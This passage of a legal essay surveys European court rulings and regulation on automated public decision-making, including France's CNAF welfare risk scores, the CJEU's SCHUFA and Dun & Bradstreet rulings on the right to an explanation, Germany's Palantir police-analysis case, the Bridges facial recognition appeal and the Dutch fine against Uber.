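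Whether retraining means that a program revises its own rules is a question of degree. A program that trains a replacement every night and installs it automatically does in effect revise its own rules, even though each version is fixed for a day, but a program replaced after several years by a version that officials have reviewed does not. The Conseil constitutionnel did not say how thorough the review must be, or whether a supplier can carry it out for the authority. The EU's Court of Justice later set a similar limit on self-learning systems that screen air passengers.

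### A human signature

Both countries' rules also depend on what counts as a human decision. The French ban covers only decisions based solely on an algorithm. If an official signs each decision, the authority can argue that neither the ban nor the rule against relying solely on a secret algorithm applies. The authority must still disclose that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's contribution on request, since that duty also covers partly automated decisions. But as Parcoursup shows, a legislature can reduce even this duty when a committee formally makes the decision.

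The Italian principle is harder to avoid because the official must be able to refute the result. Officials who cannot see the inputs, do not understand the weights or have two minutes per file cannot do this, even if they sign the decision. A court could look at how long officials spend on each file, whether they have the power to depart from the result and how often they do so. If they rarely depart from it, the program may be good, or nobody may be checking it. The authority could find out which by planting files with known errors among the real ones and counting how many its officials catch.

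In the Uber case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined how substantive the human involvement was, and the French courts now face the same question in a case about checks on welfare recipients.

### The scoring of French families

CNAF, France's national family benefits agency, uses risk scores to select households for checks. Every month its algorithm analyses the data of more than 32 million people and produces more than 13 million scores, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights group. In October 2024 the group and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État to overturn CNAF's refusal to withdraw the system, and ten more joined the case later. They argue that the system breaches data protection law and discriminates against people with low incomes, single mothers and others.

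For years CNAF resisted disclosing the version in use, and had released only parts of older ones. On 15 January 2026 it published the code of a new model, already in use that month. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, in *Mémoire en observations*, a brief he wrote as the claimants' lawyer two weeks later, describes how it works. France has begun to fill in people's monthly income for them, and CNAF has a separate model for the months before and after this change. The software goes through four programs:

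1. It calculates a score for the months without pre-filled income.
2. It looks for corrections that people made to the pre-filled figures.
3. It uses these to calculate a score for the months with pre-filled income.
4. It combines the two scores, weighting each period.

The models' weights have been published as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and a factor with an odds ratio above 1 raises the odds. In the first model, having a partner without work has a ratio of 1.3 and having a child over 19 has a ratio of 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by 1.95, which would raise a household's estimated risk from 5 percent to about 9 percent. Receiving more than €1,400 a month in benefits has a ratio of 1.9 in the first model and 2.9 in the second, while an income of twice the minimum wage cuts the odds by half or more.

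CNAF's statistical model has fixed weights, and CNAF can explain it. The weights would do well under the French test of intelligibility. The dispute is about how the model affects people and whether a human really makes the decisions.

CNAF argues that the score is not a decision, because a check begins only when an inspector opens one, and inspectors do not see the scores. The claimants reply that inspectors see the files in order of score. They cite minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, which record that inspectors check almost all files in the top 1 percent and that the committee called the scope for human intervention central (Cnaf, 2025). The claimants' evidence is strong for households at the very top of the list, since inspectors who check nearly every file there are hardly choosing among them. It is weaker further down, where inspectors check fewer files and may be using more judgement.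 The claimants also rely on *SCHUFA*, a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice treated the calculation of a credit score as a decision in itself.

### The internal study

The evidence of discrimination comes largely from CNAF's own statisticians. In October 2025 they compared all beneficiaries in 2024 with the 5 percent with the highest scores, under both the old model and the new one. CNAF gave the study to its ethics committee, which includes some of the claimants, and the claimants filed it with the Conseil d'État.

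According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, single parents, especially women, are overrepresented among people with the highest scores under the new model, as are unemployed people, people earning no more than the minimum wage and households with a member from outside the EU. His brief does not list nationality among the variables that raise the score. If the model does not use nationality, its effect on foreign households must come from other variables that correlate with it. Finding this effect required data on the whole population, because nobody could have inferred it from the published weights.

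CNAF disputes that the study is reliable or significant. One possible weakness of the study is that CNAF's inspectors check far fewer than 5 percent of households. In 2021 they made 254,158 checks because of high scores, which the claimants put at about 1.9 percent of the 13.66 million households. The claimants answer that these households fall within the top 5 percent, so the disparities are very unlikely to disappear among them. That is plausible, but the study would be more convincing if it covered the people CNAF checked.

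CNAF also argues that it needs facts such as family composition to calculate benefits anyway. The claimants reply that using a fact to select people for checks may disadvantage them, while using it to calculate a payment does not. This seems right, but it does not settle whether the disadvantage is justified. People whose benefits depend on a changing income have more occasions to make a mistake, and CNAF says its model was bound to affect poorer households more than richer ones. It adds that random checks, or checks on the largest payments, would also affect some groups more than others. To win on this point, CNAF should have to show how many more errors the score finds than random selection would, and whether a model without the contested variables would do nearly as well.

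The general results are not enough to answer that question, because they cover all of Cnaf's 29.2 million checks and predate the use of the new model. In an April 2026 press kit promoting the new model as more transparent, Cnaf (2026) reported that it detected more than €508.8 million in fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million the year before. France's rights ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, sent the Conseil d'État an opinion in October 2025 that, according to La Quadrature du Net, confirmed the discrimination.

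The new model has also complicated the lawsuit. The claimants had challenged a 2024 refusal, made when CNAF was using a model from 2018. In January 2026 they still had not seen that model's weights. They therefore asked the Conseil d'État to rule, if it rejects their main claim, that the new model made the refusal unlawful from January 2026. French procedure allows this when circumstances change during a case. Without such a rule, an authority could replace its software whenever a judgment was near, leaving the court to rule on a program no longer in use.

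The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing that spring. The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would bind courts across the EU. The Conseil d'État does not appear to have published a judgment by early December 2026.

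## Police and border screening in the EU, Germany and Wales

The French ban on algorithms that rewrite their own rules has a counterpart in EU law, established in a case about airline passengers. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send national authorities the booking records of people who fly into or out of the EU, including their itinerary, contact details and means of payment. A passenger information unit in each country runs the records through software to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

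The software checks passengers against databases, such as lists of wanted people. It also applies "pre-determined criteria" to pick out people the police do not yet know. A criterion might combine a last-minute ticket paid for in cash and a route that drug couriers often take.

A Belgian human rights group challenged the national law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether the directive was valid. In June 2022, the CJEU's Grand Chamber, which hears the court's most important cases, upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains v Conseil des ministres* by reading its text narrowly. The digital rights network EDRi regretted the result in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022).

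### Why the criteria must be fixed in advance

The CJEU held that the word "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each one, "without human intervention or review". This part of the argument relies on the word's ordinary meaning, because a criterion that the software rewrites while it runs was not determined beforehand.

The court also argued that opacity could undermine human review. The directive requires an official to review each match before the authorities act on it. The court reasoned that if the system is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why it flagged someone. The review would then have little point, and the passenger could lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter, especially if the complaint was about discrimination. Suppose police question a woman at the airport and she suspects that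 the software picked her because of where she was born. A judge can check written criteria for her birthplace or something that stands in for it, but if the software uses a network that nobody can interpret, the authority could truthfully say that it does not know why she was picked.

A model that an authority trains once and then freezes raises the same difficulty here as under the French ban. The argument about wording does not cover such a model, but the argument about opacity does if nobody can interpret the model. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, calls the exact scope of the prohibition debatable but says the court clearly insists on meaningful human involvement.

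### False matches and the people who review them

The court had figures showing that in 2018 and 2019, individual review found at least five out of six people the software flagged to be false positives. Such a high share is expected when a program looks for something rare. If ten of 100,000 passengers are couriers, a program that catches nine of them and wrongly flags only one innocent passenger in a thousand will still produce about 100 false matches, so more than nine out of ten people it flags will be innocent.

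The CJEU did not think the false matches made the system unlawful, because officials could remove them. But the system's value then depends on how well officials do this. Member states must therefore give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and reviewers must keep records that let others check their work. If the human review and the automated result disagree, the authorities must prefer the human review. The criteria must also take account of facts that point towards innocence, and the authorities must revise them regularly to reduce false matches.

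Before a case reaches court, the authorities need not reveal the criteria or the program, but the passenger must be able to understand how these work well enough to decide whether to sue. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake. This answers the Dutch government's argument about SyRI that disclosure would let people game the system, since the criteria are not made public but are open to the person who contests a result. This access helps only passengers who find out that the software flagged them.

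### How German safeguards rise with the data and methods

Eight months later Germany's constitutional court cited the CJEU's passage on opacity in a case about police databases. In 2017 the state of Hesse had bought Gotham, a data analysis program from the American company Palantir, and named its version hessenDATA. It joins records that the police used to search separately. About 2,100 people had access to it and used it in around 14,000 cases a year. Roughly 2,000 of these were about averting a danger, and in the other 12,000 the police were trying to prevent serious crimes before any specific danger had arisen.

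The records covered many people who were not suspects. Police case files contain the names of witnesses, people who report crimes and people in traffic accidents, and Hesse fed these files into the program automatically. Its interior ministry told the court that nobody in the files was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because a person became involved as soon as the police recorded something about them.

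In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over data about them. Collecting data interferes with this right, and the court held that analysing the stored data interferes with it again, because the analysis can produce knowledge not visible in any single file. The police may still analyse the data, but the conditions depend on how extensive an analysis the statute allows.

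| What the statute allows | What it must require before the police may search |
|---|---|
| Serious intrusion, such as profiles of people's movements and relationships, or a higher risk that uninvolved people come under investigation | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious intrusion, because the statute limits the data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or the protection of a particularly weighty interest |
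| Nothing the police could not have learned by slower manual work, or only the identification of dangerous places | Compliance with the limits on reusing data for new purposes |

An identifiable danger exists when specific facts, not just general police experience, indicate what kind of incident may happen in the foreseeable future and who is likely to be involved.

A legislature can lower the severity by restricting the data, for example by excluding social media, biometric data or data about people who are not suspects. It can also restrict the methods. Looking up a suspect's phone number in the force's own records is near the mild end. Using the software to find unusual patterns among everyone in the files is near the severe end, because the search produces the suspicion instead of starting from it. Using it to rate how dangerous a particular person may be is more severe still.

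The German court treated the difficulty of scrutinising the software's connections as one factor that makes an intrusion more severe. Most of the courts discussed so far asked whether a system was intelligible enough to use at all, whereas the German court made this partly a matter of degree by requiring a stronger justification for a more opaque method. This is a sensible way to limit intrusive searches, but it does less for accuracy, because a threat to life makes a search more urgent without making a wrong result easier to notice.

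The court dealt with that problem partly through separate rules on self-learning systems. It warned that their results can become so hard to check that the state can no longer oversee the technology. If the software comes from a private company or a foreign state, third parties could also manipulate or access data without anyone noticing. Police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. If the legislature wants to allow searches before there is an identifiable danger, the statute must expressly exclude self-learning systems. The court added that people may be unable to follow a complex program even when programmers wrote all of its rules, so intrusive methods of that kind also need a protective legal framework. It did not specify the safeguards, because the complainants had not properly raised that question.

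Neither state had limited the methods. Hamburg had changed "data analysis" to "data interpretation" in its statute to signal that its police would not use self-learning software, but the court found no real difference between the terms. It also gave no weight to the argument that the police did not do everything the law allowed, or that doing so was not yet technically possible. As in the SyRI case, the judges assessed what the law permitted.

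The court therefore found the precautionary power unconstitutional in both states. It declared Hamburg's void, which the police had never used, but allowed Hesse's to continue until the end of September 2023 under strict conditions, including a written explanation for each search. Both states kept the power to avert a danger because the complaints against it were inadmissible.

Much of the ruling concerns who should understand the system when the people whose data it analyses cannot. These people usually never learn of a search, so they do not sue, and courts get few chances to clarify the law. To compensate, the police must set out their detailed criteria in general terms, document them and publish them. An officer must also give written reasons for analysing particular data, and data protection officers can check these reasons, perhaps by sampling. Overseers can then compare police practice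 with the criteria and reasons, but only if the supplier lets them see how the software works.

### New police laws in Germany

The ruling led to more data analysis laws, and Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of them at both state and federal level. The Federal Constitutional Court had asked for improvements without rejecting the technique, as it had in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on how security authorities use information. The court had also listed ways to limit the data, and Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, cannot see why legislatures have made so little use of them.

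The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), the civil rights organisation behind the 2023 case, has kept litigating. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* lists three further complaints:

- North Rhine-Westphalia amended its law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint against it. The state's police may still use Gotham.
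- Hesse amended its law in 2023. GFF filed a new complaint in June 2024, arguing that the legislature had left essential rules to the police.
- Bavaria passed a law for its own version of Gotham, which, according to GFF, the police had used for at least a year without any legal basis. GFF filed that complaint in July 2025.

The court does not appear to have decided the Hesse or Bavaria complaint by early December 2026.

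The Hesse case should test the rule on self-learning systems directly, because the state lifted its restrictions on AI in December 2024. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association that also took part in the 2022 hearing, sent the court an expert opinion, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*. In it, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) argue that two completely different programs could both comply with the new statute. The statute requires methods to be reliable and largely free of error and discrimination, and it allows more complex analysis for weightier purposes, but it does not specify how the software may link or weigh the data. If the statute lets the police use AI for precautionary searches, it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 ruling.

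Kurz and colleagues also point out that a one-off inspection can become outdated, because Palantir updates its software continually and the agency head can order "essential changes" to the system. If an update changes how the program weighs a connection, nobody can reconstruct an earlier result unless the police recorded which version they were running. The statute requires a log of who used the system, but not of what the system did with the data. In Bavaria, a Fraunhofer research institute reviewed the software in 2023, which cost €430,000. According to Kurz and colleagues, the review did not estimate how often the program raises false alarms, and the version in use today is probably quite different.

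The Chaos Computer Club opposes these systems and bases a good deal of its opinion on inferences from the wording of the law and Palantir's advertising, partly because Palantir treats the internal workings as a trade secret. But the argument about versions does not depend on any of this and would apply equally to software from a supplier the club trusted.

The federal government wants similar powers for its own police forces. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, criticises the drafts for leaving open how to prevent discrimination, keep humans in control and provide an effective remedy. The powers were still only planned in October, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026). Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, finds that such tools regularly count as high-risk under the AI Act, so EU law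 will add further duties.

### Facial recognition in Cardiff

People in a police database rarely learn that an officer has searched it. South Wales Police was more open about its facial recognition cameras and put notices on its vans. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice in Cardiff, first on a shopping street in December 2017 and then at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He had not seen the notices the first time.

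The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes the force's software, NeoFace Watch, which found faces in a live video feed, turned the features of each into numbers and compared them with the numbers for faces on a watchlist. Each comparison produced a similarity score. When a score passed a set threshold, an officer looked at the two pictures and decided whether colleagues should speak to the person. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms but misses fewer people on the watchlist. The maker usually suggests a value, but the police can change it.

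On the shopping street, the police used three watchlists with 919 entries. The software suggested ten matches, two of which were wrong, and the police made two arrests. Across about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, the software may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all of people the police had no interest in.

The High Court had ruled for the police, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed Bridges's appeal on three of five grounds. *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), from the barristers' chambers Deka, called the result "a narrow victory".

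South Wales Police lost on Article 8, the right to private life, because the rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Past watchlists had included people "simply of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. The barrister Hugh Tomlinson (2020), in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, thought the Article 8 finding especially important because police might otherwise have used the technology nationwide without limits on that freedom.

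The force's data protection impact assessment was also inadequate. The force had wrongly assumed that its use of the cameras complied with Article 8, so the assessment did not properly address the risks from officers' wide discretion.

The remaining ground was the public sector equality duty, which requires authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force had never found out whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities.

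The judges rejected Bridges's argument that the two deployments were disproportionate, because they considered the effect on him very small. The ruling therefore left the police free to use facial recognition once they had better rules and had done the missing checks. The force did not appeal, and the decision binds lower courts in England and Wales.

### The buyer's duty to check

Anil Jain, an expert witness for Bridges, explained that facial recognition can be less accurate for groups that are rare in its training data. He could not say whether this was true of NeoFace, because its maker kept the details of the training data confidential, and the police did not have them either. The Court of Appeal accepted that the maker might have understandable commercial reasons for confidentiality, but held that the equality duty belonged to the police and was "non-delegable". The police had to take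 reasonable steps to satisfy themselves, directly or through an independent check, that the software did not have an unacceptable bias.

The police argued that an officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it. This check can protect people from wrongful stops, but it does not show whether the software puts some groups at greater risk of them. The court noted that people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

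The police also could not rely on an officer's analysis of past alerts. The system immediately deleted the data of everyone it did not match, so the officer did not know the sex or ethnicity of all the people it had scanned. If the software wrongly flagged ten of 1,000 women and ten of 4,000 men, the women's risk of a false match would be four times as high, but the alerts alone would show ten errors for each sex. Prompt deletion protected the privacy of passers-by but also removed the totals needed to test for bias.

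The police were still running a trial, but this made no difference. The court thought gathering such information might be even more important during a trial, before a force commits to the technology.

A buyer can meet this duty without seeing the training data or understanding the model. It could photograph volunteers from different groups, put some of them on a watchlist, have all of them walk past the cameras and count the errors for each group. It can also make the supplier's cooperation a condition of the contract. The Canadian prison service broke a similar duty by not researching its risk assessments, but that duty came from a statute about prisons, whereas the British duty applies to public authorities generally.

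The duty is still only a duty to inquire, and the judges did not find that NeoFace was biased. An authority that tests its software, finds a modest difference between groups and considers it seriously may be able to keep using the software. This duty also does not require the authority to check for errors that affect every group alike.

### When an official follows an AI recommendation

UK data protection law now provides safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, whether or not they are discriminatory. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and since 5 February 2026 the new Article 22C has entitled people to information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from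 a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Section 50C of the Data Protection Act 2018, part of its rules on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), imposes similar safeguards for law enforcement, subject to an exception.

The new safeguards would probably not have helped Bridges, because an officer judged every match. They also do not cover a decision made by a benefits official who reads an AI system's recommendation, gives it some real thought and follows it.

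Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty fills this gap. A decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. In a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, a newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, but the education secretary ordered it to introduce comprehensive ones. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. He had not established whether the council could manage without them, so the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him.

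Huq would apply this to the software as well as to the facts of the case. If an official relies heavily on a system's recommendation to refuse a benefit, the authority should have found out whether the system is suitable for such claims and how reliable it is. How much the authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how far the official relies on the system. This goes further than the equality duty in *Bridges*, because it would cover a program that performs equally badly for everyone.

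The Tameside duty is weak because courts enforce it leniently. The authority decides what to look into, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because facts about a system's reliability become central to a rational decision once an official relies on it. He is probably right about an authority that made no inquiries, but one that had read a short report from the supplier would be harder to challenge successfully, even if an independent test would have exposed serious errors.

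A claimant would also have to know that an AI system had made a recommendation. Article 22C does not require the authority to tell them, because it does not apply when the official was meaningfully involved.

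## SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet and the EU right to an explanation

Like the new British rules, the EU's GDPR reserves its main safeguards for decisions that a computer makes alone. In two disputes about credit scores produced by private companies, the CJEU ruled on when a score counts as such a decision and what the company must then explain. The rulings also matter for governments, because the GDPR covers public bodies as well as companies that decide why and how to use personal data. A welfare agency whose software refuses benefits must follow the same articles as a credit agency. Police and prosecutors have separate EU rules for their work on crime.

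### What Articles 22 and 15 require

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects in three situations: when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. A public body will usually need authorisation by law, and that law must contain suitable safeguards. The CJEU treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation that makes such a decision outside these situations breaks it even if nobody objects.

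Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them. Under paragraph 1(h), they can also find out whether the organisation makes automated decisions, and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for them.

Scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. It mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, which is part of its preamble and creates no rights by itself. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that people were therefore entitled only to general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as contesting a decision. On the first view, a lender could just say that it considers income and payment history,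 but on the second it would have to tell a rejected applicant enough to understand why they were refused.

### When a score is already a decision

The German credit agency SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the Wiesbaden Administrative Court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

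In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The court interpreted "decision" broadly, so that it can include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

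The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score, so she might not get an explanation from either company.

An organisation therefore cannot escape Article 22 by having someone formally approve the result if that person nearly always follows the score. But the CJEU did not say how heavily the person must rely on the score, and a scoring company's duties now depend partly on what its customers do. One way to test for reliance is to compare applicants with similar files just above and just below the cut-off. If refusals jump at the cut-off, the score is probably determining the decision. A high refusal rate among people with low scores is weaker evidence, since a careful loan officer might have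 refused many of them anyway.

The court's broad reading of "decision" helps opponents of the French welfare agency's risk scores. The court's argument about a gap in legal protection helps them less, because the agency both calculates the scores and carries out the checks, so it cannot say that someone else has the information.

In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the scoring was lawful. German law regulated the use of credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it validly authorised companies to produce them.

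### The ten-euro phone contract

The second dispute began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret.

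In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. The company had told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which was too little for her to understand how it had arrived at her score. The ruling became final and enforceable, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, rejected her request for enforcement. The city said the company had already told her enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling. CK then sued the city in the Vienna Administrative Court.

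That court found strong signs that the company's information was false. The score it had disclosed to CK showed very good credit, yet the assessment used by the phone operator had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. An expert whom the court appointed thought that she needed at least:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
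- the value the company gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same number of points

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. These would have let CK check whether the company really used the formula she received. Houston's teachers lacked the access to run a similar test.

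The Vienna court asked the CJEU in February 2022 what the GDPR required. The CJEU put the case on hold until it had decided *SCHUFA*, and ruled on 27 February 2025. By then, CK had held an enforceable order for more than five years, and the authorities had still not enforced it. This was partly because the order was vague. It told the company to supply meaningful information, and the enforcing authority and the Vienna court disagreed about what that meant.

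### Paragraphs 57 to 62

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely resolved the scholarly dispute. In paragraph 57, the court recognises "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and the result it reached for the person. Much like Selbst and Powles, the court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so information that does not enable them to contest it falls short of its purpose. The US appeals court in the Idaho case gave much the same reason for requiring proper notices.

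Paragraph 58 requires a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so the company could not comply by giving CK a clear account of a calculation it did not use. Elsewhere in the judgment, the CJEU says that if the real assessment differed from the one CK received, the company must explain the difference.

Under the next paragraphs, a company cannot comply just by sending a complex formula, which most people could not use, or by describing every step of the process in detail, which could bury the important ones. It must find a simple way to convey the reasons or criteria, though it need not disclose the whole algorithm. Under paragraph 61, people must be able to understand which of their data the process used, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The CJEU's press release, *Automated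 credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also understand how the process used the data. The release is not binding, but paragraph 58 already supports the same reading.

In paragraph 62, the CJEU suggests that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, meaning one that tells CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The word "could" means the national court must still decide whether such an explanation is good enough in the case before it. A company that told CK only that she would have passed at a different age might be telling the truth but leaving out other facts that had counted against her.

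The expert's list would let CK recalculate her score, while the CJEU's standard is meant to let her understand it. The judgment does not forbid a court from ordering disclosure of a formula alongside a plain explanation, but it gives her no general right to the formula. The Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to verify that the company's account is true. The CJEU answered that the account must describe what the company actually did, but did not say how she could check this.

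### An invented score and its explanation

Suppose a city lends residents money to replace old boilers, and a national law with suitable safeguards allows a program to decide on applications alone. The program calculates

score = 20 + 2 × monthly income in hundreds of euros + 3 × full years at the current address − 12 × number of unpaid debts

and refuses anyone below 60. Lena earns €1,900 a month, has lived at her address for two years and has one unpaid debt on record.

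| Item | Lena's data | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 20 |
| Monthly income | €1,900 | +38 |
| Full years at address | 2 | +6 |
| Unpaid debts | 1 | −12 |
| **Total** | | **52** |

A letter that said the city had considered her financial and personal circumstances would fail the CJEU's test for the same reason as "equal weighting" did. The following letter would probably pass:

> We have refused your application for a boiler loan. A computer program made this decision with no staff involved. It gave you 52 points, and you needed at least 60. The program used three facts about you: your income of €1,900 a month, your two years at your current address and one unpaid debt from March 2025. A higher income and more years at the same address raise the score, and unpaid debts lower it. Without the debt, you would have scored 64 and received the loan. With the debt, you would have needed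 an income of €2,300 a month or five years at your address. If any of these facts is wrong, you can send us evidence. You can also tell us about circumstances that the program did not consider, and ask a member of staff to decide your application again.

Lena now knows that if she paid the debt or it belongs to someone else, she can send proof and expect a different result. The city could also include the table so that she can check the addition. Including the formula would do no harm here because it is short, and the CJEU objected to sending people a complex formula instead of an explanation.

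She cannot tell from the letter whether an unpaid debt should count for 12 points, or whether people who score 52 are worse at repaying than people who score 60. Nor can she tell whether the program also secretly uses her postcode. To discover that, she would need other people's results, as the Vienna expert recognised. Because the score is so simple, residents could work out the formula themselves. It has four unknown numbers, the starting value and three weights, so four applicants whose circumstances differed enough could pool their data and scores and solve for them. If their solution failed to predict a fifth applicant's score, the city's description would be wrong.

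Counterfactuals are easy to calculate for a linear score because each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, but they are harder to obtain and trust for a large language model.

### Closed review of trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a data protection authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the information to that authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Under the GDPR's preamble, concern for trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

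If the city had bought its program from a company that considered the weights secret, the company's claim of secrecy would not be enough to withhold them. A judge would examine the weights and might decide that Lena needs to know that her debt made the difference, but not that it lost her exactly 12 points.

This closed review is an improvement on *Loomis*, where even the judges never saw how COMPAS worked. The consumer law commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls it a first step, noting that people still have no right to get the weightings directly from a credit agency. They also depend on the reviewer's skill, and a judge who sees a list of weights may miss a mistake that the person's own expert would notice. The Vienna court had suggested that the reviewer also check the calculation, but the CJEU describes the task only as balancing interests.

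Courts can sometimes take a middle course between secrecy and full disclosure by limiting who sees the evidence. An EU directive allows this when companies sue each other over stolen trade secrets, as long as at least one person from each side and their lawyers have access. The New Jersey judges who ordered disclosure of DNA software used protective orders in a similar way. The CJEU did not require such limits for people like CK, but its ruling lets a court disclose secret material to them in full or in part, so a court could probably restrict access this way where national procedure allows.

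### The Uber fine

Article 22 can be easier to enforce than the right to an explanation, because a regulator only has to show that no human took part in the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that it would be the second-largest GDPR fine so far.

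The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group took complaints from 171 French drivers to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The Dutch authority handled them because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) cites "the complete absence of human intervention" as the reason these counted as automated decisions. Drivers who lost access could no longer earn money through the platform. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

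The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and no court had made a final decision as of October 2026.

This case was simpler than the one the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in 2023, in which people had at least some part in Uber's decisions. The fine gives companies a strong reason to add a human reviewer, though some will be tempted to add one who approves whatever the software recommends. The fine came six years after the complaint, and no driver learns from it why the software picked them.

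### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if the decisions are not solely automated. The decision must significantly affect a person in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public benefits and scoring people's credit. Article 86 could therefore help someone whose benefits official thought seriously about an AI recommendation before following it, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR probably would not.

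Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Lena could not use it if city staff had chosen the weights in her score, because the Act does not cover software that only applies rules written by people. The duty to explain also falls on the organisation that uses the system, not its supplier. A bank or welfare office that buys a system may not know enough about it to explain its role in a decision, which could reopen the gap that the CJEU closed in *SCHUFA*.

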